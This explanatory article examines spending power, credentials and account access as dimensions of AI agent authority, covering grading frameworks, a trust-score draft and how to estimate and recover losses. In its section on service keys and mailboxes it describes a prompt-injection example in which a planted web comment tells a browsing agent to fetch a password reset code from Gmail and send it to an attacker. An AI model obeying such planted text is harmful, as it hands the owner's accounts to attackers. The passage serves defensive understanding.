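# Spending power, credentials and account access as dimensions of AI agent authority

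## What it means for an AI agent to hold money, logins or an account

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out. It acts through tools, which are other programs the model can call to fetch a web page, click a button, run code or send a message. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents a little more broadly, as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions within an environment. Some agents only look things up and write, while others pay for goods, log in to websites and accept contracts because somebody has given them the means.

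An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Delegated authority is what the principal has permitted the agent to do in the principal's name, which may be much less than the agent is able to do. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, a key or an access token. Services issue access tokens to software in place of passwords, and the tokens usually expire. A credential's scope is the set of actions it allows and the data it gives access to. A payment instrument is anything that can move money or create a debt, such as a card, a bank login or the key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

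*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) shows how an ordinary errand such as planning a holiday can require access to a user's accounts and money. An agent can search the web without anyone's permission. To check dates, it needs access to the user's calendar, which people already know how to grant to an app. To buy the flight, it needs a way to pay. South and colleagues advise against typing a card number and a budget into the prompt, because the agent will then stay within the budget only if the model follows the instruction and nobody tricks it.

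A credential usually gives an agent more access than the principal means to permit. Someone who wants an agent to reorder printer ink hands over a shop login, which also lets the agent see years of orders and the family's addresses, and return items. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends permissions that name the resource, the allowed operation, any bounds on value, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass the permission on, and what approval it needs. An ordinary password specifies none of these. Unintended access also tends to grow over time. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of SHI, remarks in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that people open permissions to solve one problem and then forget to close them, though this is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement.

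### One browser agent in four conditions

Suppose the owner of an agent that operates a web browser asks it to order one ink cartridge, and it puts ten in the basket. This mistake is realistic. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists a wrong quantity among the mistakes that the company's browser agent may make. The model and its tools are the same in every row below. The last row has no basket, so the mistake there is an amount with one zero too many.

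| Condition | What the browser opens | What becomes of the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Logged out | Public pages and public forms | A basket of ten that nobody pays for |
| Logged in to a shop, no card saved | Past orders, addresses, returns, messages to sellers | The basket waits in the owner's account until somebody notices it |
| Logged in to the shop, card saved | The same, and the checkout | The shop charges the card and ships ten; the owner has to send nine back |
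| Logged in to the owner's bank | Balances, payees, transfers, perhaps loans | Ten times the intended sum goes to the payee, and no returns desk stands in between |

The logged-out agent in the first row can still send an enquiry in its owner's name or type private details into the wrong form. "Logged out" describes only the browser, and the agent may have other access. The cloud browser that OpenAI launched in July 2026 could not sign in anywhere, yet it could track a parcel with details from a connected email account. The agent in the second row has a login but no card, but it can still spend the customer's money if the shop accepts orders on invoice, as suppliers to businesses often do.

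OpenAI's changes to the same cloud browser have moved it down the table. At launch, it worked only on public pages, and a task stopped when a site required a login or a payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the change to 25 August 2026. According to the later edition of OpenAI's page, the user types a password into a secure form that the model cannot read, and the signed-in session persists for future tasks until it expires. The agent never learns the password, but this doesn't affect its place in the table because the open session lets it act.

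OpenAI may also have changed the model in those weeks, so the comparison is not clean. Atlas, a desktop browser that OpenAI released in October 2025, allows a cleaner one. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes one agent with a logged-in and a logged-out mode, and recommends the logged-out mode to reduce the risk from attackers. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) quotes a warning in the product about attackers who might "take actions as you on logged in sites".

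Other companies have put their checks at similar points. According to 9to5Google, Chrome's agent requires the user's confirmation before it opens a banking site (the software checks the address against a fixed list) or signs in with a stored password, and it tries to pause before it completes a purchase. Anthropic's browser agent asks before it enters any financial site, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*. These checks are evidence of where the companies expect trouble, but they don't show how often it occurs.

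### Ability, autonomy and authority

The agent's authority changes between the first row and the last, but its skill does not, and its owner may still watch it just as closely. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists authority separately from an agent's competencies and describes it as the institutional dimension of agency, giving the example of a police officer's authority to make arrests. A civilian may be just as good at catching people but does not have that authority.

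Ability is what an agent succeeds at when it tries, and researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability, since a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step still has little autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy nonetheless rely on benchmarks of ability.

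Feng and colleagues also discuss agency, the power to act, which they tie to an agent's tools. An agent that can call only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. The browser example needs a further distinction because all four rows have the same tools and differ only in credentials.

Products on sale already set autonomy and authority independently. Claude in Chrome has three approval modes, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In the most cautious mode, the agent asks before it acts, and in the loosest, it acts without pausing and without automatic checks. Anthropic prohibits purchases, financial trades and account creation in all three, so even an agent with maximum autonomy may not buy anything. OpenAI's cloud browser, by contrast, may make payments, but OpenAI has designed it to ask for confirmation in the chat first. Anthropic's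 prohibition differs from the table in that it restrains the agent but leaves any card saved with a shop in place, so the limit is only as reliable as the product's safeguards. If the shop account has no saved card or credit, the agent has nothing to spend there even if the safeguards fail.

Human workplaces have long separated ability from permission. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, point out that an employee may be capable of a task and still need approval for it. They rate an agent's technical capability on one five-level scale and its permitted autonomy on another. The capability rating sets an upper bound, and the organisation then chooses a permitted level based on possible impact, reversibility and who will be accountable for the result. A highly capable agent can therefore be closely restricted, while a less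 capable one can act freely within a narrow task. However, the permission scale still mostly measures supervision. Two agents at the supervised middle level might hold a stationery account and a corporate treasury login respectively. The organisation considers that difference when it assesses risk, but the level does not record it.

A login gives an agent more ability in the everyday sense, because the agent can then do more things, but access is separate from the model. An owner can delete a saved card without changing the model, and a company can replace the model without changing the card. Authority may also need to change when the agent and its credentials have not. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) describes a trading agent that its principal approved based on assumptions about normal markets. If those assumptions fail after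 a severe disruption, the principal's rules might limit the agent to smaller positions, trades that a human approves, or recommendations only. Shajari tested software for such rules with a simulated broker. The test shows that a program can apply them in one domain, but gives little evidence of how much loss they would prevent.

Shajari's formal definition also explains why authority is hard to reduce to a single score. One grant of authority falls within another when it is no more permissive in any respect. This is a partial order, so some grants cannot be ranked against each other. For example, neither permission to spend €500 at one named shop nor permission to spend €50 at any shop falls within the other. Anyone who designs a scheme for grading authority has to decide how to treat such pairs.

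### Moving money, acting inside an account, binding the principal

Owners tend to grant an agent three different powers at once: spending money, making legal commitments and acting on accounts. OpenAI's cloud browser asks the user before it makes a "financial, legal, account, or other real-world commitment". Google says its agent may hand control back to the user to finalise a transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. The two companies divide these powers in nearly the same way.

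Moving money is the obvious power, and it does not require an account: a card number and a guest checkout will do.

An agent acting inside an account can do whatever the owner could do there, such as read, change or delete data, or send messages as the owner. It can do lasting damage without making a payment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, gives three examples of tasks that can't be undone: executing a financial trade, which moves money, and deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider, which don't.

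Binding the principal means accepting terms, signing a contract or filing a document such as a tax return. It may need neither a card nor a login, because many websites show any visitor an "I agree" button. A charge can also come later, as when a free trial turns into a subscription. Whether the law holds a principal to an agent's click is a question of liability, but Google has already told users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

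An agent that buys something with a saved card uses all three powers at once. When it presses "buy", the shop charges the card, adds an order to the account and treats its conditions of sale as accepted. An owner who wants to separate these powers has to do so deliberately, for example by giving the agent read-only access to a bank account, so that it can see the balance but not move money. The owner can also let the agent prepare a commitment and leave the last step to a person. For example, OpenAI suggests using its cloud browser to find an appointment at a US motor vehicle office and prepare the booking for the user's approval.

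### Service keys and mailboxes

Some credentials let an agent spend money even though they don't look like payment methods. Metered services charge by use. A cloud computing company, for example, bills for the hours its machines run, and a provider of language models bills for the text they process. The customer receives a key, a long string of characters that software sends with each request, and the provider adds the cost of the request to that customer's bill. Using the key creates a debt, so the key is a payment instrument. This is easy to overlook because there is no basket or checkout page, and a safeguard that checks for purchases will miss the spending. An agent can run up its owner's bill by repeating a failing request all night or starting a hundred machines where one would do.

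Tomašev and colleagues count usage charges and fees for calling other software among the costs of a delegated task. For an owner, the ability to incur these charges is also a power that somebody has given the agent. Using the agent may itself incur charges. For example, OpenAI charged business customers on flexible pricing 30 credits for each message to ChatGPT agent, a product it has since withdrawn.

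An email login is a different sort of surprise. Most websites let a customer who has forgotten a password ask for a reset, and they send a code or a link to the address on file. Whoever can read that mailbox can set a new password and walk in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* contains a worked example. A user asks the agent to choose a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it consult recent emails. On some web page the agent meets a comment that an attacker has planted, with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's site. (Text of this kind, which an agent reads and then follows as an instruction, is known as prompt injection.)

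The agent in that example only needs to read the mailbox, so read-only access, which gives an agent little power at a bank, gives it a lot of power in email. Accounts that require a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app on the owner's phone, are harder to open this way. Where accounts don't require one, an owner who gives an agent a shop login without a card and access to the family mailbox may also have granted much of what is in the bottom row of the table.

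### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can hold money, logins or an account under its owner's identity or under one of its own. If it signs in with the owner's password, the shop's records attribute every action to the owner. *RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging access tokens, calls this impersonation: within the rights that the token grants, the service cannot distinguish the agent from its owner. The standard reserves "delegation" for cases where the agent keeps a separate identity, typically with a token that names both the owner and the agent. Impersonation can still be narrow, since the standard allows limits on scope and time and even a single use, but the service's operator doesn't know that an agent is acting and can't adjust. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the physician's credentials. The portal gives it access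 to every patient record, including a video that it cannot process, and nobody notices that its diagnosis rests on the text alone. A separate identity does not by itself limit what an agent can do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats the question of who acts for whom as distinct from how much authority passes to the agent, and a service needs an answer to both. Common practice is unsettled. The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is still taking comments on its project *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, while the browser agents from Google and OpenAI sign in to shops and banks as the user.

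## Grading how much authority an agent has

Anyone deciding whether to give an agent a card or a login needs a way to compare such grants. Researchers, security specialists and governments have published schemes for classifying agents, but most describe how closely a person supervises an agent or how much the agent can affect. None of the five schemes compared below makes authority over money or accounts a main dimension. Three include it in a broader dimension, and the other two don't cover it under any main heading.

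### Where published classifications put money and accounts

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user operates the agent and directs all the work, and at level 2 the two collaborate. At level 3 the agent takes the lead and consults the user. At level 4 the user only approves certain steps and clears obstacles, and at level 5 the user can watch the agent or switch it off. The levels do not mention money. Credentials come up mainly as an obstacle, as when a level 4 agent reaches a login screen and asks the user for the password. Feng and colleagues warn that storing passwords makes such agents a greater security concern, but the level is the same whether the password opens a library database or a brokerage account.

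Other frameworks have adopted these levels, so they need to record money separately. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, uses the levels to describe autonomy. The labels can also be confusing, because "consultant" has nearly opposite meanings in two of the scales that *Defining AI Agents* sets side by side. In one, the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person calls on it, while in Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent runs the task.

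Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents on four dimensions: autonomy, generality, the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue, and efficacy, which is its power to affect its environment. To explain efficacy, they contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. They therefore treat financial authority as part of efficacy, which they grade from E.0 to E.5 by combining the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment it works in.

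Payments don't fit well into any of the environments that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish. These are simulated environments, "mediated" ones in which the agent affects the outside world only through people, and physical ones in which it handles objects. A bank transfer by an agent is real, needs no human intermediary and moves no object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a grade of E.3 when it has tools, partly because it can send commands directly to other software. The grade doesn't depend on whose accounts those commands reach. In a footnote, they suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility to the scheme, which would help distinguish one payment from another.

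*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents under six headings: legal, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, ecosystem interaction, evaluation, and safety. Financial authority is not one of them, though details of purchases or logins could come under several.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws the clearest line between authority and autonomy. It uses "action-space", or "authority", to mean the range of actions an agent can take, including the transactions it can execute. Action-space depends on the agent's tools and its permissions on them, while autonomy depends on its instructions and on how far people are involved. IMDA treats transactions as part of a general measure of access, which distinguishes reading from writing and internal systems from external ones. This measure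 doesn't distinguish an agent that can pay €5 from one that can pay €5 million, because both write to an external system. IMDA addresses the amount under autonomy, where it describes an agent that works alone but stops for approval when a payment exceeds a set sum.

IMDA also points out that an agent with a browser can do anything a person could do with one, without specially built tools. Such an agent's authority is better judged by which accounts the browser can open than by a list of its tools.

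OWASP, a community of security specialists, maintains a ranked list of weaknesses in software built on language models. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in that list, traces damaging actions to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. In one of its examples, an assistant that summarises a user's email has too much functionality if its mail tool can also send messages, too many permissions if its login allows sending, and too much autonomy if messages go out without the user pressing send. Account access comes under permissions, and spending power has no category of its own.

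OWASP's test is whether an agent has more authority than its task requires, so it can identify excess without measuring how much authority the agent has in total. A purchasing agent that needs a $50,000 limit and has exactly that has no excess, but it can still lose $50,000. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

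### A draft that ties trust levels to spending limits

One proposal does attach dollar amounts to levels. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) describes a service that would give each agent a trust score from 0 to 100 and derive its spending limits from the score. Shops and other platforms would look up the agent before allowing a payment.

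| Level | Daily total | Largest single payment | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing | Below 20 |
| L1 | $50 | $10 | 20 to 39 |
| L2 | $500 | $100 | 40 to 59 |
| L3 | $5,000 | $1,000 | 60 to 79 |
| L4 | $200,000 | $50,000 | 80 or more |

The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper with no standing as a standard. Anyone may submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. According to the notice at the top of the document, readers should cite such drafts only as "work in progress". Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI submitted this one as an individual in August 2026, and it expires in February 2027. It names his own product, AgentPass, as the service that would keep the scores.

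The basic score gives equal weight to five components: whether someone has verified the agent's code, how many of its past payments succeeded, how consistent its payments are, how long it has been active, and how few anomalies the service has detected. Each successful payment then adds a bonus of half a point, up to 30 points. An agent must also spend 7 days at L1, 14 at L2 and 30 at L3 before it can move up.

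Parts of this scheme are sensible. Every level caps both single payments and the daily total. Another cap covers the combined spending of all of a developer's agents, so nobody can multiply the limit by registering a hundred of them. Some record of an agent's behaviour is also useful to a shop that has never dealt with it.

The score is a weaker basis for the limit itself. Because it averages the components, a high mark on one can offset a low mark on another. An agent with full marks on four components and zero on the fifth scores 80 and qualifies for L4, even if the zero means nobody has verified its code. The limit also rises steeply between levels, with a change from 79 to 80 points multiplying the largest permitted payment by 50.

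A dishonest operator can deliberately build up a high score, which Sharif calls trust farming. Sixty successful payments earn the full bonus, and the waiting periods add up to 51 days. Sharif concedes that someone who behaves well for 60 days or more could reach L4, but argues that running a legitimate operation for that long may cost more than the fraud would bring in. That seems doubtful, because L4 allows $200,000 a day and the sixty payments can be small purchases the operator would have made anyway. The service would flag any payment more than five times the agent's average, but an operator could avoid this by raising the amounts gradually.

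The rule for idle agents has an arithmetic flaw. An agent inactive for 90 days loses 30 points, which the draft describes as effectively a drop to L0. But an agent with 80 points from the five components and the full 30-point bonus would still have 80 after the penalty and stay at L4.

Even a well-calculated score would describe the agent's past conduct, and a principal can infer little from that about how much money it is safe to put at risk. The formula doesn't include the principal's budget. An agent with a spotless record can still be misled by a malicious web page, and a thief who steals its key gets the limit set by that record. The record may also belong to an earlier version of the agent. In Sharif's formula, only the code check, which makes up a fifth of the basic score, directly concerns the agent in its current form. Feng and colleagues propose certificates of autonomy that a developer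 would have to renew after changing the model, prompts or tools.

Shajari's design gives such evidence a better role. The principal first sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and evidence about the agent and its circumstances then raises or lowers its actual authority within that limit. A trust score could be part of that evidence, while the ceiling would depend on how much loss the principal can accept.

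### A ladder of authority

Current products and frameworks suggest a ladder with six rungs. Suppose an office manager has an agent that deals with printer paper.

1. Read: the agent sees past orders and the account balance but can't change anything.
2. Propose: it recommends a supplier and a quantity, and a person places the order.
3. Execute after confirmation: it fills the basket and pays once a person has approved that order.
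4. Execute within limits: it orders without asking, as long as the order costs less than $100 and goes to the usual supplier.
5. Execute freely: it orders whatever it judges necessary, up to whatever the card or account allows.
6. Delegate onward or open new accounts: it passes its authority to another agent, or registers with a new supplier in the company's name.

The closest published match is Shajari's scale, which has five levels: observing, proposing, acting after approval, acting within bounds, and delegating onward. OpenAI's cloud browser is at the third level for payments because OpenAI designed it to ask first. IMDA's agent that stops only for payments above a set amount is at the fourth.

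Delegation ranks highest because the owner may lose track of the authority it creates. If an agent has shared a login with three helpers, switching off the first agent doesn't stop the others. If it has also given each helper a copy of its $200 limit, the helpers can spend $600 between them unless some system tracks their combined spending. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes that software outside the model narrow the permissions at every handover, so that a helper never has more authority than the agent that engaged it. The helper would also inherit a record of how much of the budget the first agent had already used.

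With controls like these, delegation may be less dangerous than free spending, so the sixth rung doesn't always belong above the fifth. An agent might also need approval for every payment but be free to open new accounts, which would put it on the third rung for payments and the sixth for opening accounts.

An agent's rung also depends on how its limits are enforced. OWASP recommends that downstream systems, such as the shop's or the bank's, check each request, and advises against relying on a language model to decide whether an action is allowed. Muruaga likewise argues that an approval step written into a prompt is not equivalent to one that separate software enforces. An agent with an unrestricted company card and an instruction to confirm each purchase is on the third rung by permission but the fifth by credential, and its grade should record both.

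### What the ladder leaves out

Two agents on the same rung can have very different spending limits. In Sharif's draft, L1 and L4 both let an agent execute within limits, but the largest payment allowed at L4 is 5,000 times the largest allowed at L1.

Actions can also differ in reversibility, which is whether someone can undo an action and how much money or effort that takes. A shop may take back unwanted ink cartridges. Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer once the network has confirmed it, so the owner depends on the recipient to return the money. IMDA includes reversibility among the factors that determine how risky an agent's actions are.

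The choice of counterparty, the other party to a deal, affects who can end up with the money. An agent that can pay only the existing electricity supplier may pay too much or pay twice, but it can't pay a stranger. Combining permissions can remove this protection. If the same agent may also edit the supplier's bank details, it can send the money anywhere, although each permission looks modest by itself. Muruaga gives a parallel case in which an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send external email leaks a document by doing one after the other.

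Duration is how long the grant lasts. A login lent for an afternoon may allow the same actions as one lent for a year, but the longer grant leaves more time for mistakes to accumulate.

A cap on payments doesn't limit an agent's power to legally bind its principal. An agent could accept a three-year service contract with the first month free and spend nothing that day.

### Three agents compared

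The three agents in this table are invented. The first is a budgeting assistant that reads a household's bank transactions and suggests savings, through a connection that doesn't allow transfers. The second is a shopping agent with a virtual card that has $200 on it in total, works at any online shop and expires after 30 days. The third is a company's purchasing agent, with logins at twelve suppliers that send monthly invoices. The company has told it to keep each order below $5,000, but the suppliers would together extend $60,000 of credit.

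| Attribute | Budgeting assistant | Shopping agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rung | 2, propose | 4, execute within limits | 4 by instruction, 5 by credential |
| Amount | None | $200 in total | $5,000 an order by instruction, $60,000 in credit |
| Reversibility | No payments to reverse, though nobody can recall leaked data | Refund or card dispute, depending on the shop | Returns for stock items, little hope for custom orders |
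| Choice of counterparty | None | Any shop that accepts the card | Twelve known suppliers |
| Duration | Until the household disconnects it | 30 days | Until somebody closes the logins |
| Power to bind | None | Conditions of sale, perhaps a subscription | Purchase contracts and suppliers' terms |

The budgeting assistant gets a low grade because its read-only access is to a bank account. Read-only access to a mailbox should get a higher grade, since the agent could read password reset codes.

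The other two agents have the same permitted rung, but neither agent's authority includes all of the other's. The purchasing agent can reach 300 times as much money but can buy only from suppliers the company already knows, while the shopping agent can pay a newly opened fraudulent shop.

### Whether one grade is enough

A single overall grade hides this difference. Ranking the two agents requires deciding how many dollars the freedom to pay a stranger is worth, and a household and a company could reasonably give different answers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the problem by giving each agent a profile with a separate value on each of four dimensions and no total.

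A grade can also mislead when an agent's authority changes. Suppose the company lowers the purchasing agent's order limit to $1,000 but lets it register new suppliers. Shajari would call this a lateral reconfiguration, because the grant becomes narrower in one respect and broader in another. A grade based mainly on dollar amounts would fall, even though the agent could now pay people it could not pay before.

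Deployers can reply that they need a simple rule, because a manager with forty requests for access is unlikely to study a six-row profile for each, and payment software has to return a yes or a no. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites the levels of driving automation as a graduated scale that has served as a basis for both regulation and industry practice. But those levels mostly describe one thing, how the driver and the car share the driving, and authority over money has no comparable single quantity.

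A deployer can keep its rule simple by grading each agent on its worst attribute instead of an average. A company might routinely approve agents by rung, but require a person to review any agent that can pay a new recipient, sign a contract longer than a month, or make irreversible payments. The reviewer would then see the full profile only for agents where it is likely to matter.

This rule is too strict for small sums, since it would send the $200 shopping agent to review just because the card works at any shop. The company could exempt agents that can't cost it more than $250 in total. The shopping agent would qualify only if it were also barred from taking out subscriptions, because a subscription can leave the company owing money after the card stops working.

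## Estimating how much an agent could lose

A company that exempts agents costing at most $250 has to work out what each agent could cost. The starting point is exposure, the most an agent can lose before someone stops it. Exposure is the smallest of three quantities:

- the funds and credit within the agent's reach
- the cumulative cap, which is the largest total the agent may spend in a stated period
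- the per-transaction cap, which is the largest single payment it may make, multiplied by the number of payments it could make before someone stops it

The owner may get some of the money back, so the net loss is:

Net loss = exposure × (1 − share recovered)

### The worst case

In a hypothetical example, an agent can make up to 30 payments an hour of up to $100 each, and it has access to $5,000. Its owner checks on it every eight hours. The caps alone would allow 240 payments between checks, or $24,000, but the agent can reach only $5,000, so its exposure is $5,000.

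Checking every four hours would not help, because the agent could spend everything in 50 payments, which would take an hour and 40 minutes. Hourly checks would reduce the possible loss to $3,000.

A daily cap of $300 reduces the exposure to $300, or $600 if the unchecked period crosses midnight. The agent can use up the cap in three payments, but then it can't spend more until the next day. An owner who looks at 8 p.m. and again at 4 a.m. could find that the agent spent $300 on each side of midnight. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes a rolling cap, which counts everything the agent has done in the preceding period. A rolling 24-hour cap would hold this agent to $300 overnight as well.

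An estimate should count a cap only if something other than the model enforces it. The purchasing agent described earlier could therefore lose $60,000, the full credit at its suppliers, despite its instruction about order size. The funds within reach should also include overdrafts and any automatic top-up from another account.

Some agents can lose an unlimited amount of money. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) finds that this is true of 13 of the 26 systems it examines that use language models to trade options. One way is to sell somebody the right to buy shares at a fixed price without owning the shares. If the price rises, the account holder has to buy the shares at the market price to deliver them, and that price has no upper limit. A cap on payments wouldn't prevent the sale, because the seller receives money when the sale is made. Unlimited losses are also possible with two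 brokers' products that require the customer to approve every order.

### The average case

Expected loss, the average loss over many months, accounts for how likely losses are, which exposure does not. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 600 purchases a month, gets 0.5% of them wrong and loses $40 on each error after refunds. Its expected loss is then $120 a month, from three errors.

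Expected loss helps an owner decide whether the agent is worth using. If the agent saves ten hours of work a month, an expected loss of $120 is probably worth accepting. The owner can also use expected loss to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. Reviewing each of the 600 purchases for 30 seconds would take five hours a month and prevent at most $120 of losses.

How much money to put within an agent's reach should depend on exposure. A household with $5,000 in savings shouldn't give an agent access to all of it just because average monthly spending is $120, since the agent could empty the account in one night. A large company could easily accept the same exposure.

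Exposure and expected loss also require different safeguards. The $300 daily cap cuts exposure from $5,000 to $300 but barely changes the expected loss, because an ordinary $40 mistake fits under the cap. A more accurate model reduces the expected loss but not the exposure.

The owner can calculate exposure by looking up balances and caps, but the error rate is much harder to find. Documented incidents show that agents make spending mistakes, but not how often, because nobody counts the purchases that went right. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 tasks each, in which the agents used real cryptocurrency to buy data from simulated sellers. The agent made at least one payment or budget error in 119 of the 960 runs, or about 12%, though three models made none.

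Completing 80 tasks without an error is only limited evidence of a low error rate. A model that made errors on 2% of tasks would still have about a one-in-five chance of completing all 80 without one. At that rate, the expected loss in the example would be $480 a month instead of $120. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 tasks without an error.

The benchmark's error rate doesn't apply directly to ordinary shopping, because about a third of the tasks tested agents against dishonest sellers and a single task could involve a dozen purchases. The benchmark also can't be used to estimate the cost per error, since some of the duplicate payments were for a tenth of a cent. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also operates the service used to run the models.

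### Getting the money back

The share recovered depends on the payment method and on the kind of mistake. The rules below are American.

Military Consumer, a US government site, recommends credit cards because they offer more protection and let the customer dispute a charge. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, notes that federal law protects cardholders against unauthorised use. Charges made by an agent that had the cardholder's permission to use the card may not legally count as unauthorised.

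Nacha writes the rules for the ACH network, which carries ordinary bank transfers in the US. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* allows the sender's side to reverse a payment within five banking days if it was a duplicate or had the wrong recipient, amount or, in some cases, date. This does not cover an agent that buys the wrong goods at the right price. The sender's bank may still ask for the money back for any reason, but the recipient's bank must only reply and need not return it, according to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* (2024). Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) warns that even a permitted reversal can fail, because the recipient's bank need not process it and may send it back if the account lacks the funds.

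Wire transfers are harder to undo. Once the recipient's bank has accepted a wire, New York's commercial code (section 4-A-211) allows cancellation only if the order was unauthorised, a duplicate, for too much money or to someone not entitled to it. In *Scams*, Georgia's Consumer Protection Division advises victims to contact the FBI, especially within three or four days, because the FBI may be able to work with the bank to reverse the wire.

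Instant bank transfers leave even less time. *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (eCFR, 2022), the federal rules for one such system, requires the recipient's bank to credit the money immediately after accepting the payment. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* describes these payments as irrevocable, with no guarantee of recovering money sent to a wrong account number. The FTC (2022) warns that only the recipient can return a cryptocurrency payment.

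The table applies these rules to two mistakes. In either case the owner can also simply ask the seller for a refund.

| Payment method | The agent pays the same bill twice | The agent buys the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Dispute the second charge | A dispute is possible but weaker, since the seller delivered what the agent ordered |
| ACH transfer | Reversal within five banking days, if the recipient's bank cooperates | The sender's bank can ask, and the recipient's bank can refuse |
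| Wire | Grounds for cancellation, though the money may have moved on | No grounds for cancellation |
| Instant transfer | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Cryptocurrency | Only if the recipient sends it back | Only if the recipient sends it back |

Nobody seems to publish recovery rates for agents' mistakes, and the closest figures concern fraud. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* covers 3,574 incidents in 2025, in which victims sent $833 million to accounts in the US and banks froze $507 million of it. The FBI calls this a 61% recovery rate, but the frozen money may not all be returned, and the process covers only reported cases that meet the FBI's criteria. At that rate, an owner whose agent lost $5,000 would have a net loss of $1,950. If the agent had sent the money to a thief in cryptocurrency, the owner would probably lose all of it.

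If an owner rarely checks an agent's payments, the agent has time to make more of them, and the deadlines for recovering the money may pass before the owner notices. When deciding how much to put at risk, it is safer to assume that none of the money will be recovered.

### Debts and losses that the formula misses

The formula counts only payments made before someone stops the agent, but some charges come later. With a $300 daily cap, an agent could buy twenty $15 monthly subscriptions in one day. The renewals would cost another $300 every month without exceeding the cap, so the owner could lose $3,600 in a year from an agent whose estimated exposure was $300.

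An agent's contracts can also cost more than its owner intended. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that negotiates for several days over server hardware. Partway through, the company that owns it lowers its limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent has checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. The company's exposure therefore remains $20,000 even after it lowers the limit, and its practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

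*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) measures an agent's exposure by adding up the penalties on all the contracts it holds. This works if every contract states what it costs to break. Chen's more pessimistic *Insuring Every Action* (2026) prices an agent's actions as an insurer would, and treats commitments to outsiders as harder to insure than large payments because one side can't cancel the other's rights by itself. An owner can combine the two approaches by counting a contract's exit penalty if it has one and its full price if it doesn't.

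An agent can also cause its owner to lose access to an account. If a marketplace suspends a seller because the seller's agent broke its rules, and the seller normally earns $400 a day there, a ten-day suspension costs the seller $4,000 even though the agent spent nothing. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss a similar problem with customer-service agents, which can suspend a customer's account or change how a firm shares data. They suggest that each institution score such actions on its own severity scale and apply a ceiling to them as it would to money. The scores would depend on judgement, but an estimate that left these actions out would count their harm as zero.

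### The same error in many agents

When a business provides agents to many customers, losses from the agents' errors tend to average out if the errors are independent. For example, if 1,000 customers each have an expected loss of $120 a month, the expected total is $120,000. If the errors are independent and cost $40 each, the actual total will stay within about 4% of that figure in most months.

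Errors by agents that share a model are often correlated. In tests by Chen and colleagues, sellers sometimes asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again on all nine occasions, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused on all nine. A billing fault that triggered such requests everywhere could therefore make nearly every customer whose agent ran on Sonnet 5.5 pay twice. If all 1,000 agents used up a $300 daily cap on the same day, the loss would be $300,000, which is 2.5 times the expected monthly loss. An individual household can ignore this, but a provider, bank or employer with many agents should add up the agents' exposures as well as their expected losses.

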